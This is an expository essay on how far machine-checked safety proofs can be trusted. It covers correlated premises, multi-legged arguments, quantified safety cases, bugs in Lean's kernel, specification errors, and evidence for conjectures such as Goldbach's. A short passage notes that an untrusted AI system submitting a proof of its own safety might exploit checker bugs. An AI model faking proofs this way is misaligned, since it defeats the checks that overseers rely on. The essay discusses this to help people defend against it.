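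Even a small chance of a shared error removes much of the benefit of having two premises. Suppose each premise has a credence of 0.9, as before, and they are independent except for a 2% chance of a mistake that makes both false. The probability that both fail is then about 0.027 instead of 0.01, and most of it comes from the shared mistake. If both proofs also need a third premise, such as that the specification is right, adding more proofs that need it does not reduce the doubt about it. With a doubt of 0.05 about the specification, two independent premises at 0.9 guarantee a probability of safety of only 0.94.

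Safety engineers call this kind of argument multi-legged. A British defence standard, for example, suggested using a logical proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much confidence such a pair provides that a safety system will fail on fewer than one in a thousand demands. In the testing leg, the system passes thousands of tests, but the oracle, which judges whether each output is right, might be faulty. In the verification leg, a proof shows that the system meets its specification, but the specification might be wrong. Littlewood and Wright connected these possibilities in a Bayesian network, which models how the probability of each variable depends on the others.

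The table gives the doubt that remains in three of their examples, with the figure that someone would get by simply multiplying the doubts from the two legs:

| Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs | Doubts multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| 0.034 | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.00001 |

The second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt in the first example but barely improves on testing alone in the second. In the second example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right, but the chance that both are wrong is 10%, not the 4% it would be if the two were independent. A simpler calculation in the same paper shows how much this dependence matters. It assumes that the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong and that verification never errs when the specification is right. The final doubt is 0.00022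 if the oracle is sure to be right whenever the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is sure to be wrong in those cases.

In the third example, adding the second leg, successful verification, to 10,006 successful tests lowers the imagined expert's confidence from 0.9996 to 0.967, even though verification alone would raise it from 0.80 to 0.966. The expert is almost sure that the specification is right, but thinks there is less than a 1% chance that the system is free of failures. Verification would catch nearly every imperfect system if the specification is right, but in the model every system passes if the specification is wrong. A pass is therefore more than a hundred times as likely with a wrong specification. After both legs succeed, the probability that the specification is wrong has risen from 0.0003 to 0.037. The expert also expects a wrong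 specification to come with a faulty oracle, so the successful tests also become much weaker evidence.

This is consistent with the rule for two proofs. The rule guarantees at least the credence in the better premise after both proofs are known, and here the second success lowers the expert's trust in the first leg's assumption. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts hold beliefs like these, and they doubt that some of the numbers in the third example are realistic. They assumed that a wrong specification lets everything pass because this was cautious and kept the mathematics manageable. The second example doesn't depend on such strange beliefs, and it is the more useful warning. A developer who wants a second proof should look for a premise that would fail for different reasons than the first.

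### Guarantees that depend on each other

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that each component is safe under some assumption about its surroundings, and then prove that the other components' guarantees make that assumption true.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this for agents built on language models. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the people there and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and the rules, and would reject, for example, a plan to enter a room during a rest period. The second layer assumes that the plan is acceptable and checks whether the robot has been certified for the present conditions. If a clinical procedure has closed Room 15, this layer blocks the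 visit. The third layer assumes that the plan is acceptable and the conditions are suitable, and controls how the robot moves.

Suppose the first layer works on 99% of runs, the second on 98% of those where the first works, and the third on 97% of those where both work. All three then work on 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 of runs, or about 94.1%. If the percentages are instead each layer's overall success rate, the failure rates add up to 6%, so all three layers still work on at least 94% of runs. These figures describe failures that vary from run to run, unlike a doubt about a conjecture, but the arithmetic is the same. Bensalem and colleagues consider it an open problem to estimate such figures from an agent's actual runs, which are not independent samples from a fixed source.

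The method becomes circular if two components rely on each other. Suppose a tank of poisonous gas has two valves with separate controllers. One theorem shows that the first valve is shut if the second is shut, and another shows that the second is shut if the first is shut. Together, the theorems do not prove that both valves are shut, because they are also true when both are open. Someone certain of both theorems could therefore still have any degree of confidence that the tank is safe.

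Engineers can repair this argument by adding a starting point and an order in time. Suppose both valves start shut, and each controller keeps its valve shut for the next second if the other valve has been shut until now. If a valve ever opened, there would be a first second in which one was open. But both valves were shut until then, so both controllers would have kept them shut for that second too. This is a contradiction, so neither valve ever opens. The robot's three layers avoid the problem more simply because their assumptions run in one direction, from the plan to the conditions to the movement.

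### Putting numbers on a safety case

A single theorem rarely covers a complex system. Developers may instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, breaks the main claim into subclaims until each one rests on evidence. A step can also have a sideclaim, which lists the conditions that make the step sound. Ideally every step is deductive, so the whole case resembles a proof with many premises. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calculates confidence in the main claim by multiplying the confidences in all the claims that rest on evidence. A more cautious alternative adds up the doubts about those claims.

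Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this to a fragment of a safety case, an argument that an advanced AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The fragment claimed that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. Its three subclaims and four sideclaims needed seven estimates in all. Multiplying illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9 gave a confidence of about 0.17. The doubts added up to 1.5, so adding them gave no guarantee. By either method, each estimate would have to be about 99.3% for the overall confidence to reach 95%.

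Barrett and colleagues expect such estimates to be very hard to justify. They had 50 copies of a small language model estimate the chance that each of eight known objections to the case was correct. For seven of them, the answers were between 62% and 73%. The figures are rough but far above a doubt of 0.7%, though further work might answer many of the objections.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that adding any claim that isn't certain lowers the result, so a more thorough case can look worse than a careless one. This is less of a defect than it seems, because leaving out a claim the argument needs only hides the doubt, and the refined rule gives less or no weight to a claim the argument doesn't need.

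Neither calculation can fix a bad argument, and the rule about adding doubts applies only where the conclusion follows from the premises. In their checklist, Barrett and colleagues warn about circularity, as when a test that seems to show that an AI lacks some ability was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the published template behind this cyberattack case supports one of its main claims with evidence but no argument.

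Graydon and Holloway (2016) raised a broader objection in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report on twelve methods of calculating confidence. They knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Most of the proposals offered only an example with a plausible answer as evidence, so Graydon and Holloway changed the examples to see what answers the methods would then give.

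One example was an argument that a system was safe because its engineers had dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Another method averaged the confidence in the subclaims. With one subclaim at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system may go into service.

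Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these results come from applying numbers to arguments before checking them for soundness. Under their approach, assessors would reject a case before calculating anything if its hazard list had a 0.01% chance of being complete. Their calculation also multiplies by the confidence in the list, so lowering that confidence from 99.9% to 85% reduces the confidence in safety from 89.9% to 76.5%. They consider the example with ten subclaims contrived, because ten small pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence than the whole.

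They have also stopped recommending multiplication and the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for large cases and depend little on how the argument is organised. In their new method, they choose the formula based on how the subclaims are related. They still consider multiplication exactly right for a sequence of steps like the one Barrett and colleagues studied. For independent lines of evidence they multiply the doubts, so two lines at 95% and 90% confidence give 99.5%. If one line covers only concerns that the other already covers, they use the higher confidence alone.

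The new method can give a lower figure for two lines than for one. If assessors are only 90% confident that the two lines are independent and sufficient, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from the first line alone. For two proofs this would be far too pessimistic, because each proof is enough without the other, so credence in safety can't fall below credence in the more credible premise, even if the premises are related.

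The formula for separate hazards can err in the other direction. In their example, three groups of hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the confidence in the subclaims about them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%. This average is reasonable if each confidence figure is the chance that the system is safe when trouble comes from that group. But if the figures are credences in three premises that must all be true, the doubts add up to 35% and the guarantee is only 65%.

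The soundness check deals with many of the counterexamples, but it doesn't supply the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. The sum of doubts follows from the rules of probability, so only the credences people put into it need that kind of testing. If an expert gives each of ten premises a credence of 99%, the doubts add up to 0.10 and the stated guarantee is 0.90. But if the expert is habitually right only 90% of the time when saying 99%, the doubts should add up to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

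## What must hold besides the premise

The premises in the last section all appear in the theorem. A safety proof also depends on conditions that are not in the theorem. Suppose an engineer proves that the single-lock valve machine is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Even if the conjecture is true, the gas could escape because the software that checked the proof has a bug or the valve has rusted.

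Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees that a deployed system is safe:

1. The verifier, which is the program that checks the proof, is sound. It accepts only genuine proofs.
2. The theory, meaning the axioms and rules that the proof uses, is consistent. It never proves both a statement and its negation.
3. The definitions are adequate, so that the formal safety claim means what people mean by safety.
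4. The model matches the deployed system, so that the system can do nothing that the model cannot do.

The proof can't establish these conditions, because it relies on them. Doubts about them add to the doubt about X, just as doubts about extra premises would. If someone's doubts about the four conditions total 0.01, they can't get a guarantee above 0.99, even from a premise as credible as Goldbach's conjecture.

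### The checker and the theory

Lean checks every proof with a core program called the kernel. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition. Anything follows from a false statement, so someone who exploits such a bug can "prove" that any system is safe.

In July 2026 Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and version 4.32.1 fixed it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already fake a proof in cruder ways. The bug did not affect people who checked suspicious proofs with comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for this.

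Another bug from the same month was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. It passed Lean's check only because it exploited a mistake in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. This time comparator gave no protection. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but the developers note that one proof could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda at once, as Kumar demonstrated.

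Version 4.34.0, released in September, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found them with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and nanoda also accepted a proof of False that used one of them. The third was in the runtime, the software underneath the kernel. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make a 32-bit counter overflow and use the resulting corruption to produce a proof of False. The Lean project says that all three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source and not for people checking their own work.

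A mathematician writing an honest proof is therefore very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident. The risk is greater when an AI system submits a proof of its own safety, because the user may not trust the system and it may be good at finding bugs. Running several independently written checkers helps, but the bug that nanoda shared with the kernel shows that their errors aren't fully independent.

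The theory has to be consistent because an inconsistent theory proves everything. When the safety claim has the form "no exploit exists", consistency is also enough for a proved claim to be true. Kang and Kim consider a theory that proves a program has no exploit when one exists. Running the program on that exploit until something goes wrong is a finite calculation, which any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce. The theory would then prove both that there is an exploit and that there is none, so it would be inconsistent.

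A conditional guarantee needs slightly more than consistency. A consistent theory can falsely prove that a number with some property exists, without being able to produce one. If it falsely proved that Goldbach's conjecture has an exception, it would also prove "if the conjecture is true, the system is safe" for every system, because a refuted statement implies anything. Kang and Kim's argument still works if the theory stays consistent when we add X as an axiom.

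Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then someone has to trust the stronger theory. This is probably the least worrying of the four conditions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page about a verified operating-system kernel, says that if the axioms of its logic were inconsistent, mathematics would have a much bigger problem than one kernel.

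### Definitions that mean something else

A checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification describes what they want. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports such a mistake in security software that AI coding agents wrote and verified. One routine, in an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The specification contained the same mistake, so the agent proved that the routine met it. Tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

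Such mistakes are fairly common. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier tool, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Each bug let an incorrect program pass verification. The problem also affects very small programs such as leftpad, which adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Many people have submitted proofs that their version of leftpad is correct, but according to Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), someone has argued that most or all of these versions have bugs.

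DafnyCert checks whether a specification allows at most one output for each input. This catches specifications that are too loose, but not one that allows only a wrong output, as FrodoKEM's did. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project in which AI agents built verified checkers, concludes that specifications are the main remaining risk. Different checkers can catch each other's mistakes about proofs, but they all use the same specification, and AI agents increasingly write the specifications too.

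### The match between model and machine

The seL4 kernel, which controls access to a computer's hardware and isolates other programs from one another, is one of the most thoroughly verified programs in use. Klein (2009) announced a proof that its code meets its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the startup code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were correct.

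On some processors, the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct, because an automatic tool now checks its output against the verified source code. The proof still assumes that about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that the hardware runs within its operating conditions, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The seL4 team advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions first, since they are much more likely to cause trouble than the logic or the proof checker.

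Some of them concern code that someone could verify, and the team has already verified an earlier version of the startup code. But the list can never be empty, because a proof is about a mathematical object, and only observation can show that a particular chip behaves like it. Kang and Kim see the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a failure of this kind, in which the deployed system differed from the model that people had tested.

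They argue that proofs can share the first three conditions but not the match with the deployed system. The kernel that checks a proof about a valve also checks proofs in pure mathematics, including the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If someone finds a mistake in the checker, the theory or a standard definition, correcting it benefits every proof that uses it, and a long period in which no one finds one is evidence for all of them. A new machine has no such record, so engineers have to compare it with its model, and repeat the comparison after every change, while attackers look for differences the engineers missed.

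This is true of checkers and theories but less true of definitions. Thousands of proofs may share a definition of the prime numbers, but a new encryption scheme or AI system usually needs a specification that no earlier proof has used. So a developer should expect to do new work on both the specification and the match between the model and the real system.

### The record of verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to keep the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and used a tool that disturbed the network and file system, for example by duplicating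 messages. They spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols.

They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols:

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to its surroundings | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that it would receive each request in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true |
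| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified if the underlying prover crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Most of them came from wrong assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Chapar's servers, for instance, exchanged updates over a connection that could lose or duplicate messages, but the algorithm had been verified only for a reliable network. The theorem was still true, but its premise did not hold, so clients could see an old value after a newer one had replaced it.

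IronFleet's developers disputed one bug. Their specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did this anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues removed the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee exactly-once execution. People who rely on a theorem can easily read more into its conclusion than its authors intended.

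For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, and 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing totals, because those systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, finding no bugs in the verified protocols after a long search suggests that the proofs worked. The 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the sample, though, so verifying only the protocols would have left nearly all the bugs in place, including 230 in storage and 160 in management tools.

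The study covered three research prototypes and concentrated on code and specifications, so it may undercount bugs elsewhere. But other tests show a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a verified compiler. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 test of a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program's unverified archive reader. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every program written in Lean relies on.

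A newer study, Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), is less reassuring about the verified parts. It reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that developers had presented as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi attributes much of the problem to unclear statements about which code the proofs cover. Cryspen gives a developer's view in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reporting that HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, had only "several" bugs in nine years of use.

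Verification has clearly removed many errors from the code it covers. But researchers who looked hard at verified systems usually found flaws, so none of this evidence justifies reducing doubt about a whole system to one in a million.

### When the argument is less certain than its answer

The four conditions matter most when the doubt in the premise is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain why in *Probing the Improbable*, which is about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. An estimate gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

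P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and we put the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed at one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million risk from a flawed argument. Adding the risk if the argument is sound brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had said one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

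Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand may be optimistic. A statistical study of medical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory is a good example. Some people feared that the collider might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because similar collisions happen in nature all the time without destroying stars or planets. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

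In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula includes the chance of disaster given a flaw.

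A stated probability of disaster becomes less informative as it gets lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing fears that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole. Nobody can be nearly that confident that an argument in physics contains no mistake.

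Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. A machine-checked proof makes calculation errors very unlikely but does much less to prevent errors in the theory or model. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Checking every line of their calculation by computer would not have revealed the omission.

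One objection is that this reasoning would make us fear even dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that we have no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than to fear not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The developer of a powerful AI couldn't give the same answer, because there are specific ways in which turning the AI on could be worse than leaving it off.

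Independent arguments can reduce the risk. A later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate. It also argued that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so astronomers would have noticed their effects, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that we can still see. A disaster would require all these arguments to fail. Similarly, a proof that the valve stays shut is more useful alongside a gas detector and an evacuation plan, which don't depend on the same model of the valve.

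For the valve machine, suppose there is a one in a million chance that Goldbach's conjecture is false. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that one of the four conditions fails, and a one in ten chance that the gas escapes if it does, this adds a risk of one in 10,000, which is 100 times the risk from the conjecture. Replacing the conjecture with a proved theorem would reduce the total risk by only about 1%, so inspecting the valve would be a much better use of the engineer's time.

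### Premises that are nearly true

In the same LessWrong discussion, harfe also considered a premise that is known to be false, not just uncertain. Suppose someone assumes that the world obeys Newton's laws and proves that a piece of software is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The world doesn't obey those laws exactly, but harfe thought that, depending on the details, the proof could still be strong evidence that the software is corrigible in the real, quantum world.

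"If X then S" implies nothing about S when X is false, even if X is close to the truth. The formulas for updating on a proof don't help either, because someone who gives X a credence of zero learns nothing from them. Any support for S when X is false has to come from a further belief that the proof would still work with slightly different physics.

A safety proof would often still hold even if the physical theory it assumes isn't strictly correct. Ord and colleagues call a theory adequate if it predicts the relevant facts with the required precision, even if it isn't strictly correct. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for calculating the orbitals of electrons. A proof about how a robot's arm moves would probably still hold under quantum physics, but a proof about the transistors in the robot's processor might not, because transistors depend on quantum effects.

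Another commenter replied with a story in which a small deviation reverses the result. A team proves that training will produce a corrigible AI, using equations in which the system changes by infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, and one of them sends the system the wrong way at a point where it could go either of two ways. The AI kills everyone, even though the proof checker had accepted every line of the proof.

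A small example shows how this can happen. Let a single number *x* describe the system, and let training move *x* downhill on a curve with two valleys, a safe one at *x* = 1 and a dangerous one at *x* = −1, with a hill between them at 0. On the curve (*x*² − 1)²/4, the slope is *x*³ − *x*, and each training step replaces *x* with

*x* − *h*(*x*³ − *x*),

where *h* sets the step size. Training starts at *x* = 2. With infinitely small steps, *x* slides down to 1 and stops there, so we can prove that the system becomes safe. With *h* = 0.1, the first step takes *x* from 2 to 1.4, and it still ends at 1. But the slope at 2 is 6, so with *h* = 0.4 the first step subtracts 2.4 and *x* lands at −0.4, on the other side of the hill. From there it slides down to −1.

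The theorem about infinitely small steps doesn't show how large the steps can be before training can miss the safe valley. A better theorem would state that training ends in the safe valley for every step size below 1/3, which is true for this curve and starting point. A real training run can satisfy this new premise exactly, and an engineer can check it in the settings.

DragonGod replied, roughly, that if reality doesn't meet a theorem's conditions, the people who proved it chose conditions that were too restrictive, and they should weaken them and test them against experiments as they go. DragonGod pointed out that results about idealised computers carry over to real ones with minor adjustments. This is a good answer when people know which deviation matters and can quantify it. It is less convincing for some of the commenter's other worries, such as contractors running part of the training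 in the wrong order, because nobody can list every such mistake in advance.

For a conclusion to weaken gradually, the theorem has to cover a range of premises instead of a single exact one. It should guarantee that if the real system deviates from the ideal by at most *ε*, the outcome deviates by at most *f*(*ε*), which shrinks to zero as *ε* does. The assumption of independent failures can be relaxed in this way. In the earlier example of two redundant components, independence gave a bound of one in a million. If a shared cause also disables both once in 100,000 uses, the bound rises to about 11 in a million, which is still far better than the bound of one in a thousand without any assumption about independence.

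Even when *f*(*ε*) shrinks to zero, it can be uselessly large for realistic deviations. Suppose each step of a process adds an error of at most *ε* and multiplies any existing error by at most *k*. After *n* steps the total error is at most

*ε*(*k*ⁿ − 1)/(*k* − 1).

If *k* is 2, then after 30 steps the bound is about a billion times *ε*, so a deviation too small to measure could change the outcome. If *k* is 1/2, the error never exceeds 2*ε*, however long the process runs. A theorem about an ideal system is therefore more useful when the real system tends to correct its own errors, as a thermostat does.

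The safety claim also needs a margin. Suppose a tank is safe at pressures up to 10 bar. If the theorem shows only that the ideal system stays at or below 10 bar, the slightest deviation could make the real one unsafe. Suppose instead that it shows the ideal system stays at or below 9 bar, and that errors never exceed 2*ε*. Then the real tank is safe as long as *ε* is at most half a bar, which engineers can check by measurement.

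Sometimes the best response to a false premise is to claim less. One of seL4's theorems is that secrets don't leak from one program to another. It assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could travel. The seL4 team says this is false, because an attacker can learn things from how long operations take. The theorem still rules out leaks through the channels the model covers, but users who worry about timing need other protection.

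The valve machine allows something similar. A single exception to Goldbach's conjecture would eventually make the machine open the valve, even if the conjecture held for every other even number. But we can prove a weaker theorem, that the valve stays shut until the machine reaches the first exception. Computers have checked the even numbers up to four quintillion, so a machine that tests a million of them per second would keep the gas in for more than 60,000 years, whether or not the conjecture is true.

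## How far to trust an unproved mathematical premise

The risk calculations for the valve machine assumed a one-in-a-million chance that Goldbach's conjecture is false. A long list of confirmed cases doesn't justify that figure by itself. The list is strong evidence only if any counterexample would probably have been found by now.

Suppose someone starts with a credence of *x* in a conjecture, and let *q* be the probability that a search would find no exception if the conjecture were false. If the search finds none, Bayes' rule gives a new doubt of

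(1 − *x*)*q*/(*x* + (1 − *x*)*q*).

Let *q* be the probability that the search would find no exceptions even if the premise were false. If the search finds none, someone who started undecided (*x* = 0.5) ends with a doubt of about 0.001 if *q* is 0.001, but 0.47 if *q* is 0.9. A longer search reduces doubt only by lowering *q*, and estimating *q* requires some theory about where the exceptions would be.

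### The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture

In 2014, Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi reported the computer search up to 4 × 10¹⁸. In that range, the smaller of the two primes never had to be larger than 9,781, so no large number came close to being an exception.

There is also a theoretical argument, which treats the primes as if a lottery had picked them:

1. Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm.
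2. There are about *n*/2 ways to split *n* into two whole numbers. Both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *n*)², so we should expect about *n*/(2(ln *n*)²) pairs of primes.
3. If the pairs were independent, the probability that none of them works would be about exp(−*n*/(2(ln *n*)²)), where exp(*y*) means *e* to the power *y*.
4. At *n* = 4 × 10¹⁸, ln *n* is about 42.8, so we should expect about 10¹⁵ pairs. The probability of finding none is a decimal point followed by more than 400 trillion zeros.
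5. Adding up the probabilities for all larger even numbers multiplies this by only about 2,000, because they keep shrinking.

The total, which is the expected number of exceptions beyond the search, is practically zero. At *n* = 100, the same formula gives 2.4 pairs and a 9% chance of none, though there are actually six. So nearly all the risk of an exception was among small numbers, which people have checked.

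But the primes aren't chosen at random, and the argument can fail badly. Nothing in the five steps requires *n* to be even, so they also suggest that every large odd number is the sum of two primes, which is false. If two whole numbers add up to an odd number, one of them is even, and the only even prime is 2. So an odd number *n* is the sum of two primes only if *n* − 2 is prime, which rules out 11, 17 and infinitely many others.

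In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood corrected the estimate for patterns like this, which come from divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on. For even numbers the correction raises the expected number of pairs by at least 32%. In its most precise form, their formula predicts about 5,400 pairs for one million, and the true number is 5,402. Such close agreement is better evidence than the absence of exceptions alone, because an unknown pattern strong enough to remove every pair for some large number would probably also disturb the counts for smaller ones. The remaining doubt is whether such a pattern exists. The figure of one in a million is a judgement about that and isn't based on the 400 trillion zeros.

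### Conjectures that failed after a long run of successes

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every *n* ≥ 2, at least half of the numbers from 1 to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, exactly half of the numbers from 1 to 10 do: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, where the numbers with an even number of prime factors outnumber the rest by one.

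The hundreds of millions of successes in a row amounted to far fewer independent tests than they seemed to. The count of "even" numbers minus the count of "odd" ones, divided by √*n*, behaves like a constant of about −0.68 plus an endless series of waves. The conjecture fails when enough waves peak together to outweigh the constant. But the waves depend on ln *n*, so they get longer as *n* grows. The slowest completes a cycle each time *n* grows by about 56%, which happens only about 46 times before the first counterexample.

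In 1897, after calculating a table up to 10,000, Franz Mertens made a related conjecture that leaves out numbers divisible by a square larger than 1. He conjectured that the "even" and "odd" counts of the remaining numbers up to *n* always differ by less than √*n* when *n* is above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the difference exceeds √*n* infinitely often, though they did not find a counterexample. In calculations up to 10¹⁶, the difference stays comfortably within Mertens's bound, below 0.6√*n* from *n* = 33 on.

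Steve Gonek has conjectured that the largest values of this ratio grow like a power of ln ln ln *n*. That triple logarithm is about 1.3 at *n* = 10¹⁶ and would be only 3.6 for a number with 10¹⁶ digits, so nobody could detect the growth by computation. But A. E. Ingham gave a theoretical reason for doubt in 1942, when he showed that Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures would both require exact arithmetical relations between the frequencies of the waves, which nobody had any reason to expect.

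The third example is about π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate, in its modern form li(*x*), adds up 1/ln *t* for *t* up to *x*. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives 78,498 primes up to one million, against an estimate of about 78,627. The estimate is too high everywhere anyone has checked, which is up to 10¹⁹ according to plusbeauxjours' fact-checking page *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*. Yet Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(*x*) overtakes li(*x*) infinitely often, and later work located a reversal near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Here too, the reversals happen because oscillating terms occasionally line up and outweigh a steady offset.

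In all three cases, the offset or limit that a wave must exceed to produce an exception grows no faster than the waves themselves. Each cycle therefore has some chance of producing an exception, and over infinitely many cycles an exception becomes nearly certain, even if each chance is small. For Goldbach's conjecture, the expected number of pairs of primes grows from about 2 at *n* = 100 to 10¹⁵ at the end of the search, so later exceptions are increasingly unlikely and their probabilities add up to almost nothing. Confirmed cases are strong evidence when we have reason to expect exceptions early, but weak evidence when the quantity in question changes with ln *n* or more slowly.

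The evidence for Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture was of a different kind. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours one unit away, which gives about 2*n* pairs. If the grid is shrunk so that five steps make one unit, most points have 12 partners at that distance, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds diagonal ones, and the total rises to about 6*n*. Larger grids allow more partners per point, but the total still grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, the number of pairs is below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

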